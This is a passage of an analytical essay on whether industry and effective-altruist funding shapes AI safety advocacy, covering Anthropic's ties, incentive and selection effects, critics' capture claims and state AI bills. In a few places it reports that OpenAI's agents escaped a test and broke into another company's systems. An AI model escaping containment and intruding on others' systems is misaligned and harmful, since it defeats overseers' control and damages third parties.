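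| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment | Since January 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at Brookings, former Federal Reserve chair | Since 2026 |

Robinson had the clearest link to effective altruism. Effective Ventures was the legal home of several of the movement's organisations, and he later became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism while still a trustee. Shah used to be managing director of GiveWell, which has long supported Bahl's charity. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

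The newer trustees come from national security, law and economics. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, Shah was the only one of the four trustees with a background in an effective altruist organisation. The claim that effective altruists run the trust is out of date, though it would have been plausible in early 2025, when Shah, Bahl and Robinson were its only members.

Trustees own no Anthropic equity and the company pays them only for their time, so any bias in its favour would have to come from something other than shares, such as friendship or a shared outlook. When Robinson left, he said he was glad that "Anthropic remains in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission", according to Anthropic (2026). He may have been right, and polite farewells are normal, but he was also the head of the movement's central organisation, vouching for a company that many in the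 movement want to restrain.

### How Anthropic describes the connection

Anthropic's leaders play down these ties. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the term and thought it was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee who works on Claude's character, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

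Three early members of Anthropic's team, Amanda Askell and the co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have publicly taken the Giving What We Can pledge. Askell was once married to William MacAskill, who helped to start the effective altruism movement. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

One Anthropic employee who does identify with the movement replied that the quotes were misleading in isolation. He said effective altruism influences the company far more than it influences almost any other large firm, but far less than it influences the movement's own organisations. He also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists. His description seems fairer than Daniela Amodei's. She is entitled to reject the label, but anyone who read only her answer would badly underestimate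 how many people and friendships the company and the movement share.

### How ties could shape opinion without an order

Equity gives employees a reason to stay. Suppose a safety researcher gets shares worth $2 million, a quarter of which become hers at the end of each year. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $1.5 million. She might lose much less by writing an article that calls for a pause in AI development, because one researcher's article seldom moves a share price. The shares therefore put more pressure on her to stay than to avoid saying any particular thing. Once she has decided to stay, though, it is more comfortable to believe that the company does more good than harm. 80,000 Hours says that some people don't leave as soon as they think they should because of these "golden handcuffs". Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit or see the shares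 fall, but still expects an "ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

People who own no shares may still hope for a job or a grant. For example, a policy researcher at a nonprofit whose funding runs out in two years might have time for one report, on the safety practices of either Anthropic or a company that never hires from her field. She knows that Anthropic might employ her one day and that its staff will soon have billions to donate. Nobody has threatened her, and she may be wrong to think that criticism would be held against her. If she picks the other company because it feels safer, her report can still be accurate, but if enough researchers do the same, the public will read too little about Anthropic's faults.

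Researchers who hope to work for governments or independent evaluators also have a reason to avoid ties to frontier AI companies, because those employers may be wary of hiring someone with a financial stake in one.

Friendship can change what people believe as well as what they are willing to say. Most people are slower to accuse a friend than a stranger of recklessness, and they listen longer to a friend's explanation. Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community", so critics and staff are often friends. 80,000 Hours advises people who join a company to keep friends outside it and to avoid talking only to people whose incomes depend on its success.

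But a friend inside a company may also know things that outsiders don't. Someone who moves closer to that friend's view might be giving in to social pressure or learning from better information, and will find it hard to tell which. For this reason, Carlsmith wouldn't promise to keep all his old opinions at Anthropic. He had already published many of his views on AI, so readers can at least compare his new writing with his old.

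Selection doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Suppose 1,000 people want to work in AI safety. Half think that careful companies should keep building advanced AI, and the other half think that all companies should stop. Funders and employers mostly share the first view and find those applicants more convincing, so they support 40 percent of them and only 10 percent of the others. The field then has 200 people who want careful companies to continue and 50 who want everyone to stop. In general:

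*share who favour continuing = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)*

Here *p* is the share of applicants who favour continuing, *a* is their chance of getting support, and *b* is the chance for everyone else. With *p* at 0.5, *a* at 0.4 and *b* at 0.1, 80 percent of the people who get support favour continuing. If the same preferences decide who gets the senior posts, then out of 1,000 original applicants, 80 who favour continuing and 5 others will reach them, and the share rises to 94 percent.

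Everyone in this example is sincere, including the funders. A survey of the field would still find a large majority for a view that only half of the applicants held. The survey would be a poor guide to which side had the better arguments, because the majority came from the funders' choice of whom to support.

Selecting people by their beliefs can be reasonable. Medical schools turn away applicants who deny that germs cause disease, which benefits patients. The same could be true here if funders chose people for the quality of their reasoning and those people tended to favour continuing AI development. Distinguishing this from selection for the conclusion itself would require information about rejected applicants, which funders and companies rarely publish.

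Some evidence suggests that staff at AI companies are selected for favourable views of their employer. 80,000 Hours warns job applicants that most staff will speak honestly about the good their company does, but are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". People who lose that belief are also more likely to leave, which raises the remaining staff's average opinion of the company even if no individual's opinion improves.

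Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he accepts that it employs a large share of the field's talent, and that this could lead to groupthink and make people less willing to speak out against the company. He also wrote that he was more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic and would perhaps push harder for regulation. His hiring shows that selection at Anthropic does not keep out everyone who disagrees with its leaders.

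Donors who worry about AI are also likely to favour applicants who worry about it. Selection by donors could therefore make the field too friendly to AI companies, too pessimistic about AI, or both. Critics who use selection to explain only one of these biases give an incomplete account.

### People who gave up shares to speak

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company was using departing employees' equity to make them sign agreements not to criticise it or disclose that the agreements existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking the loss of shares that he said were most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later stopped the practice, after a public outcry in May 2024, and said it would not take back shares that former staff had already earned.

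Because of the agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI before then is also weak evidence of what they thought of the company. Some may have been content, and others may have been protecting their savings.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the initial training of AI models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he left without any shares because staff must stay six months before they own any. He told her that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". In his resignation post, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

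Coxon criticised OpenAI, his previous employer, as well as Anthropic. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so a sceptic might otherwise suspect him of helping a rival. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and reports that he said he was leaving the industry.

Both cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings about AI are only a way to raise the value of AI companies. A person who wanted to profit from the warnings would have kept the shares. Recognition is another possible reward. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Kokotajlo has become one of the best-known forecasters in the field. It still seems unlikely that either would have risked so much for a claim he didn't believe.

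Their sacrifices are much weaker evidence that the warnings are true, because people also give up a lot for mistaken beliefs. Coxon's evidence about Anthropic's conduct is limited too. He told Mills he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would make it cut corners in future.

The resignations also don't show that people who stay are insincere. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also believed that the company was trying its best. Hubinger kept his job and his pay, so he gave up less by speaking than Coxon did by resigning. But his statement was awkward for a senior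 employee to make about ten weeks before the company sold shares to the public.

Two or three outspoken people can't show how common silence is. If a researcher shares Coxon's fears but says nothing while she waits to receive her shares, or stays at the company because her friends do, journalists have nothing to report.

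## Who says that industry money explains AI safety advocacy, and what do they claim?

Critics make four main accusations about the money behind AI safety advocacy. Some say it draws attention away from harm AI already does. Others say it buys rules that shield the leading companies from competition. Officials in the Trump administration say wealthy donors manufactured the alarm. Campaigners for a pause in AI development, and some effective altruists, think the money makes advocates too lenient towards Anthropic. These critics sometimes contradict one another, and several have investments, grants or elections at stake too.

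### Distraction from present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the best-known argument that AI safety distracts from existing harms in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), which appeared weeks after FTX collapsed. She wrote that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. She argued that the donors who funded research on hypothetical superintelligence had also invested in the companies racing to build larger models, while the people those models already harmed got little money or attention.

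A year later, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported the same worry about Congress. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, predicted that a focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said Congress might not manage both because it tends to deal with a technology once and then stop paying attention. He said whoever sets the topic that one time therefore shuts out everyone else.

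In a second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that very few of the people who came to him about AI catastrophe also asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

The same article contains more direct testimony that money changed what researchers worked on. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher formerly at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said her superiors there had repeatedly pressed staff to focus on catastrophic biological risks to win grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The centre replied that its work on large-scale threats long predated its first grant in 2016, and that it did not work on existential risks. Connell's is a single account that the centre disputes, and it concerns biology rather than AI, but few critics have offered anything as specific.

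The usual reply is that governments can handle both subjects. Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesman for the think tank RAND, told Politico that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the movement, agreed that Washington should do both. But he also called questions about racial bias in face recognition a "major distraction", roughly the view that Gebru's side feared people like him held.

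The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi provided better evidence in 2025, when they published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This counts against the claim that warnings about existential risk distract the public from those harms. The finding is less relevant to Congress, where committee time spent on one subject can't be spent on another.

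Present and future harms have also become harder to separate since Gebru wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, doing the kind of damage that safety researchers had warned about for years.

### Protection from competitors

Critics who allege regulatory capture start from the cost of obeying rules. If a licence to develop AI cost $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a company with $20 billion a year in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Raji told Politico that licensing would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it. Politico's reporters named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that would benefit, and noted that both had financial and personal links to Moskovitz.

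Rules could be even more burdensome for open models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but the developer of an open model can do neither after releasing it. A duty to prevent misuse could therefore amount to a ban on open models.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument in more general terms in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Baptists and bootleggers", named after two groups that wanted bans on alcohol, Baptists on moral grounds and bootleggers because illegal liquor was profitable. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation kept out start-ups and open models. He added that people who draw a salary or grants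 for spreading alarm are probably bootleggers too.

Yandle's theory is useful because it applies even when the Baptists are sincere. A sincere advocate can still help a company that wants the same law for worse reasons, so proving sincerity doesn't refute the theory. Andreessen's addition about salaries and grants is weaker, because it would make every paid campaigner against smoking or drunk driving a bootlegger.

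Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules on frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources, and so would give an advantage to start-ups building less dangerous systems. In the example above, if the law covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, the start-up would pay nothing, while its largest competitors would still owe $20 million each. But if the start-up later wanted to build a frontier model, it would face a cost that the established companies could already afford. Whether a safety law entrenches established companies depends on details like these, so the charge has to be tested against actual bills.

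Some advocates may accept concentration for reasons unrelated to profit. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that many in the movement think a few closely watched companies would be safer than a large number of them. If he is right, some of them would support the policies that the capture theory predicts even if none of their donors owned shares in those companies.

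Licensing is also a poor example of a policy that Anthropic bought, because the company's co-founder Jack Clark came out against it in June 2023, saying it "looks like picking winners". Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, and so had Jason Matheny, who headed RAND and sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Matheny's colleague Jeff Alstott sent a detailed proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, said this was because the draft was unfinished.

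### The Horizon fellows

Politico's most concrete example of influence was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022, in Politico's words, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By the autumn of 2023, the three senators who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's chief lieutenants on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

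A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund similar fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, nonetheless regarded Horizon's funding as a conflict of interest. He said fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

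Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not choose applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not assign fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview.

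Politico did not identify any provision that a fellow had written to favour OpenAI or Anthropic. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under senior aides, while Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Zwetsloot's best argument was that Congress employs too few experts of its own and needs them partly to avoid being "overpowered by corporate lobbying". An office without a fellow might turn to the companies' lobbyists for advice instead.

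### David Sacks and Jack Clark

The accusation of regulatory capture became a quarrel between the White House and Anthropic in October 2025. On 13 October, Clark (2025) wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that something complex was happening inside AI systems that people could not fully explain or predict, and that he found this "inherently very scary". Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quoted his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature".

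David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI, answered the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He also said the company was chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that a week later Dario Amodei rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's views on AI. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company. Gyauch-Lewis points out that Hoffman has described his own giving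 in terms close to effective altruism's, so he was not a neutral witness.

Sacks had set out his reasoning more fully that May. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring December article, quotes him as calling job losses and uncontrollable superintelligence "legitimate things to worry about". He complained that Anthropic hyped these risks beyond any evidence, and inferred that it must have an agenda. That inference depends on the claim of hype, because if the evidence justified Clark's level of fear, no agenda would be needed to explain it.

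By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a specific proposal, backed by Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks said it would really be a government agency that had to approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted "pure regulatory capture". Long waits for approval would delay Anthropic's models too, but a company with other products on sale can wait more easily than a start-up trying to release its only product.

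A month later, after Amodei had called for a slower pace, Sacks asked why anyone who thought frontier AI might end humanity would run a frontier AI company. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that he wanted Amodei to explain how Anthropic would make AI safe or let someone else lead the company. It is a fair question that many people in AI safety also ask. Anthropic's traditional answer is that if others will build the technology anyway, it is better to have cautious people at the front. The radio host Erick Erickson offers a commercial explanation instead in *The Resurgent Doomers*, arguing that Anthropic wants Washington to stop its rivals from advancing before Meta's open models catch up.

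The blogger thezvi gives the best short reply to both men in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He writes that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so they can speak. A company that used fear to lobby would presumably encourage them to speak. This counts against the capture theory, but not decisively, because a company might want frightening statements to come only from its chief executive, at times he chooses.

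### A manufactured alarm

Another group of critics claims that donors built the field of AI safety and thereby created the fear of AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter on what she calls AI panic, calculated that effective altruist donors had spent about half a billion dollars on AI risk. She argues that so much money can make a fringe view look like a consensus, because it pays for institutes, fellowships, journalists and open letters that all appear to support it. Sacks calls the result a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

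An anonymous researcher quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* said that constant repetition had led much of Washington to take existential risk for granted and to skip research on the question "Is there risk?"

The Trump administration took up this criticism in September 2026. The Defense Department's slogan against effective altruism was part of a wider campaign of pro-AI memes, which Gold (2026) covered in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*. Scribner reported that Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, said the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology" that he considered dystopian. Forlini reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

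A Trump political adviser from outside the White House then wrote a memo that circulated inside it. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network. He or she called the family and professional ties around Anthropic "The Anthropic knot". Most of those ties are real. But the adviser also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without connecting any of them to Dario Amodei, which suggests that the aim was to make him unpopular with conservatives.

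Other critics have tried to document the coordination. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, examines an open letter of July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the letter, and the article traces their leaders and funders to effective altruism. Some of its links are weak. It counts as a link one leader's past job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. It also says Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, although he was one of several founders and the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its president.

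In *Follow the Power*, the pseudonymous commentator amuse examined how news of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic spread. Three professional advocates shared his post within 15 minutes, and two of them worked for Encode AI and the AI Futures Project, which Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund supports. The grants listed for those two organisations and the AI Policy Institute total more than $4.6 million over two years. Tallinn had also invested early in Anthropic, so he had a stake in the company Coxon left and funded groups that publicised Coxon's warning. The writer admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

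These details make it likely that an existing network helped to spread Coxon's message. But advocacy groups of every kind prepare for news that suits them, and people may have shared the post because they already agreed with it. The network also could not have produced the July break-in, which began inside OpenAI's own tests. Lieu told Politico in 2023 that he wasn't sure AI posed such extreme threats. In 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, he introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as proof that the danger was no longer theoretical. The Stanford Review notes that he has also accepted donations from Anthropic, so a determined critic could still attribute his position to industry money.

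Defenders often concede that the money mattered. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP at an effective altruist conference in October that without the movement's pioneers, nobody would take AI risk very seriously even now, Khaleej Times reported. He meant this as praise, but Weiss-Blatt could accept almost the same statement as an accusation, because they disagree more about whether the danger is real than about who drew attention to it. In 2023, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy drew a comparison with pandemics, saying that people had also derided his organisation's work on those as speculative until COVID-19 arrived.

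The claim that donors created the fear from nothing is harder to defend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom worried about superintelligence years before large grants existed, and Singer lists OpenAI's runaway agents, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay as the events that provoked the administration. Donors probably made the warnings louder and better organised. Estimating how many people would share them without that help would require looking at experts and voters who never took the money.

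### Too soft on Anthropic

Campaigners at groups such as PauseAI, who want companies to stop building more powerful models, have nearly the opposite complaint. They think advocates who depend on Anthropic's shareholders and staff for money, jobs and friendship treat the company as the responsible one and ask too little of it. Some effective altruists share this worry. Kevin Bass makes a hostile version of the same argument in his attack on the evaluator METR.

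The more careful proponents of this view argue, without alleging hypocrisy, that employees who believe in Anthropic will naturally give to work that is compatible with the company carrying on, such as evaluations, alignment research and voluntary safety frameworks. They will less often give to people who want to shut it down. An organisation that needs their donations can therefore lose the ability to say "Anthropic must stop", even if it never wanted to say it. This pressure should grow as the donations do. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked a possible $40 billion a year in new giving to two stock market listings.

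In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) argues that a utilitarian can often convince himself that whatever benefits him also serves the general good. Someone who plans to give away most of his Anthropic shares, for example, could come to see a higher share price as lives saved and a damaging report about the company as lives lost. Stock also repeats a former employee's recollection that an interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He was unsure whether the job depended on his answer.

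Some evidence suggests that grants can keep people quiet. Several researchers who criticised effective altruism's influence in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* asked for anonymity because they or their employers relied on funders linked to the movement. They feared that criticising the funders' priorities would offend them. This doesn't show whether people are equally afraid to criticise a company in which funders hold shares.

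However, effective altruists are among Anthropic's harshest public critics, and donors do not all share the same views. Anthropic employs thousands of people, some of whom share the critics' doubts and may fund groups that oppose it. Government institutes and older foundations also pay for AI safety work. Moskovitz himself said on the day of the listing that Anthropic should slow down. The charge would look stronger if groups that demanded binding limits on frontier companies grew more slowly than the rest of the field over several years. It is too early to tell, because most of Anthropic's money has yet to arrive.

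### Why capture and softness pull apart

Industry money makes advocates press harder for strict regulation according to the capture theory, but less hard according to the softness theory. If a nonprofit with a grant from Good Ventures campaigned for a costly licensing law, Sacks could count that as evidence for his view, while a pause campaigner would have to admit that the grant had not made the nonprofit timid. If the nonprofit stayed silent instead, its silence would support the campaigner's view and weaken Sacks's.

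According to thezvi, restrictions on what staff can say are tightest at Anthropic. This is also what pause campaigners would expect, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that the company spreads fear on purpose. Amodei's call for a slower pace fits that belief better, and Erickson interprets it as a plan to freeze competitors. But critics who think Anthropic's friends never ask it to slow down have to explain why its own chief executive did.

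A more precise theory, combining the two, would be that advocates support rules that cost Anthropic less than its rivals and stay silent about rules that would cost it more. To test that, someone would have to compare particular bills and work out how much each would cost Anthropic and its rivals. Finding that advocates want regulation, or that they are polite about Anthropic, would not be enough. People who cite both findings as proof that money controls the field have a theory that almost nothing the advocates did could disprove.

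### What the critics stand to gain

The critics also have conflicts of interest. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, including Mistral, a French developer of open models, so it would lose money under the kind of law he warns against. Sacks is also a venture capitalist. In November 2025, while he was shaping the government's AI policy, the New York Times counted at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI among his investments. He disputed the newspaper's account.

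AI companies' money also pays for campaigns against regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI laws and that Andreessen Horowitz also backs. He later withdrew from a second donation of $25 million, according to a report that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. If regulation clearly benefited the biggest companies, it would be odd for the president of one of them to pay to prevent it.

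The administration's interests are political as well as economic. Forlini reports that it feared losing ground to China, and that a slowdown in AI might bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Curi and Caputo report that, with midterm elections approaching, Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics. Sacks complained that other people had reasons to amplify fear in an election season, but his own side had just as good a reason to ridicule it. One of the movement's fiercest anonymous critics in Curi and Caputo's article, a Democratic donor who called its AI safety claims "bullshit", had invested in an AI company.

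Critics on the left have less money at stake, but they also compete for grants and attention. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says she was fired, and Google says she resigned. Time describes her as a torchbearer for responsible AI, and she now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, which started with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. If the government spent its time on extinction risk, it would have less time for the problems her institute studies. Venkatasubramanian, who worried that Congress would ignore existing harms, had co-written the Biden White House's blueprint for dealing with them.

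Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the movement a dangerous cult and warns that the company's IPO will bring it billions. In the same post, Torres asks readers for 97 more paid subscriptions to cover the year's bills. Pause campaigners might also receive some of the movement's funding if donors came to distrust the organisations that now get most of it.

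## Do the policies that advocates support match the companies' interests?

The policies that advocates support often match Anthropic's positions, but much less often those of the rest of the industry. Safety groups funded by effective altruists have taken the same side as Anthropic on most recent bills. Those bills exempt small developers, and OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the first of them, which is evidence against a plan to shut out start-ups. There is more support for the suspicion that companies negotiate to weaken safety laws until they find them acceptable.

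### What capture would look like

If donors' money buys Anthropic protection from competitors, the advocates they fund should back rules that are expensive for small developers and cheap for Anthropic. Anthropic should support those rules early and without much bargaining. Other established companies should support them too, because they would get the same protection. When a rule would cost Anthropic a lot, the advocates should stop supporting it or stop talking about it.

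A sincere advocate would do some of the same things as a captured one. She would want rules for the companies with the most dangerous models, and Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, might well agree. She would differ mainly in how she treated small firms and how she responded when Anthropic objected.

Five measures since 2024 allow a rough test. Most define size partly by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The usual cut-off is 10²⁶ calculations.

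| Measure | Main duty | Size threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, be able to shut models down, hire an outside auditor every year | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training costs | Governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force |
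| RAISE Act, New York (2025, amended 2026) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 after the amendment | Governor signed it |
| Federal pre-emption (2025–26) | Stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules | None in the 2025 proposal, 10²⁶ operations in the FRONTIER Act | Senate rejected the first version, Congress is still debating the second |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit | Much the same as SB 53, with the audit only above $500 million in revenue | Governor signed it |

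The next table lists the positions. Google and Meta often left the argument to trade groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), to which both belong.

| Measure | Safety groups with EA funding | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Co-sponsored it | Asked for changes, then gave cautious approval | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Co-sponsored it | Endorsed | Asked to follow federal or European rules instead | Called it a positive step after it passed | Trade groups opposed |
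| RAISE Act | Supported | A co-founder criticised it, the company welcomed the final law | Welcomed the final law | An industry alliance it co-founded opposed | Trade group opposed |
| Pre-emption | Opposed the 2025 version | Opposed, unless a strong federal law comes first | Wants it, after Congress copies the state laws | In favour | In favour |
| SB 315 | Favoured mandatory audits | Endorsed | Endorsed | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed |

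### From SB 1047 to Illinois

SB 1047 is the best test of the theory because it was the strictest of the state bills. The Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored it through its campaigning arm. The other sponsors were Encode, a youth advocacy group, and Economic Security California Action, which came from outside the AI safety field. In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and argued that Congress should handle the subject.

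Anthropic's interest in a less restrictive bill put it at odds with the advocates who were supposedly working on its behalf. In July 2024 it asked for changes that would have removed a planned state agency and let the state punish companies mainly after a disaster, without judging their safety plans in advance. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, accepted some of these changes. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain.

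SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, dropped most of what the companies had opposed. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to do what they published. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before the governor signed it. The company had published a safety policy of this kind since 2023, so the law required little new of it. OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or in Europe. PYMNTS quoted OpenAI's warning that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without making anyone safer.

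In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly complained that New York's RAISE Act was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's co-author, replied that it applied only to the largest developers, and Encode continued to support it. Clark's objection is some evidence against the capture theory, under which he would have kept quiet about harm to small companies. But the fines would also have applied to Anthropic, which gave the company its own reason to object.

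The final version of New York's law looked much like California's. *Show Your Work*, a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that New York lawmakers passed an audit requirement, then quietly removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence. By the time the law was final, OpenAI had adopted a strategy that its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism". A Politico article from May 2026, reproduced by Encode AI, describes it as lobbying state legislatures for safety laws "that the industry can live with", so that the big states together set a national standard.

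Illinois went further and kept the audit requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state's House passed SB 315 unanimously and that OpenAI called it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country. Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to support the bill. The tech trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed it because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods yet.

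In 2026, OpenAI endorsed the yearly audit in SB 315, two years after it fought SB 1047, which also contained one. SB 1047 would also have let the state sue a company for failing to take reasonable care, and SB 315 has no comparable duty. OpenAI may have changed its mind about regulation, or it may have found a form of regulation that exposes it to less risk.

SB 3444, another Illinois bill, would have benefited AI companies much more clearly than SB 53 or SB 315. It would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they met certain conditions. The law professor Gabriel Weil said developers would get "near total protection from liability" in return for a very weak requirement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill and said its approach reduced serious risks while keeping the technology available. Lehane later said the company's blanket support had been an oversight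 and that it had never backed the liability shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

### Who wants Congress to overrule the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ban, while Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted national rules in place of differing state ones.

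OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would have Congress adopt the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then pre-empt the states. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the blueprint line by line and found that it spelled out pre-emption far more fully than the tests and standards meant to replace state law. If Congress started with pre-emption, the easier part, companies could spend years under neither the state laws nor their federal replacement.

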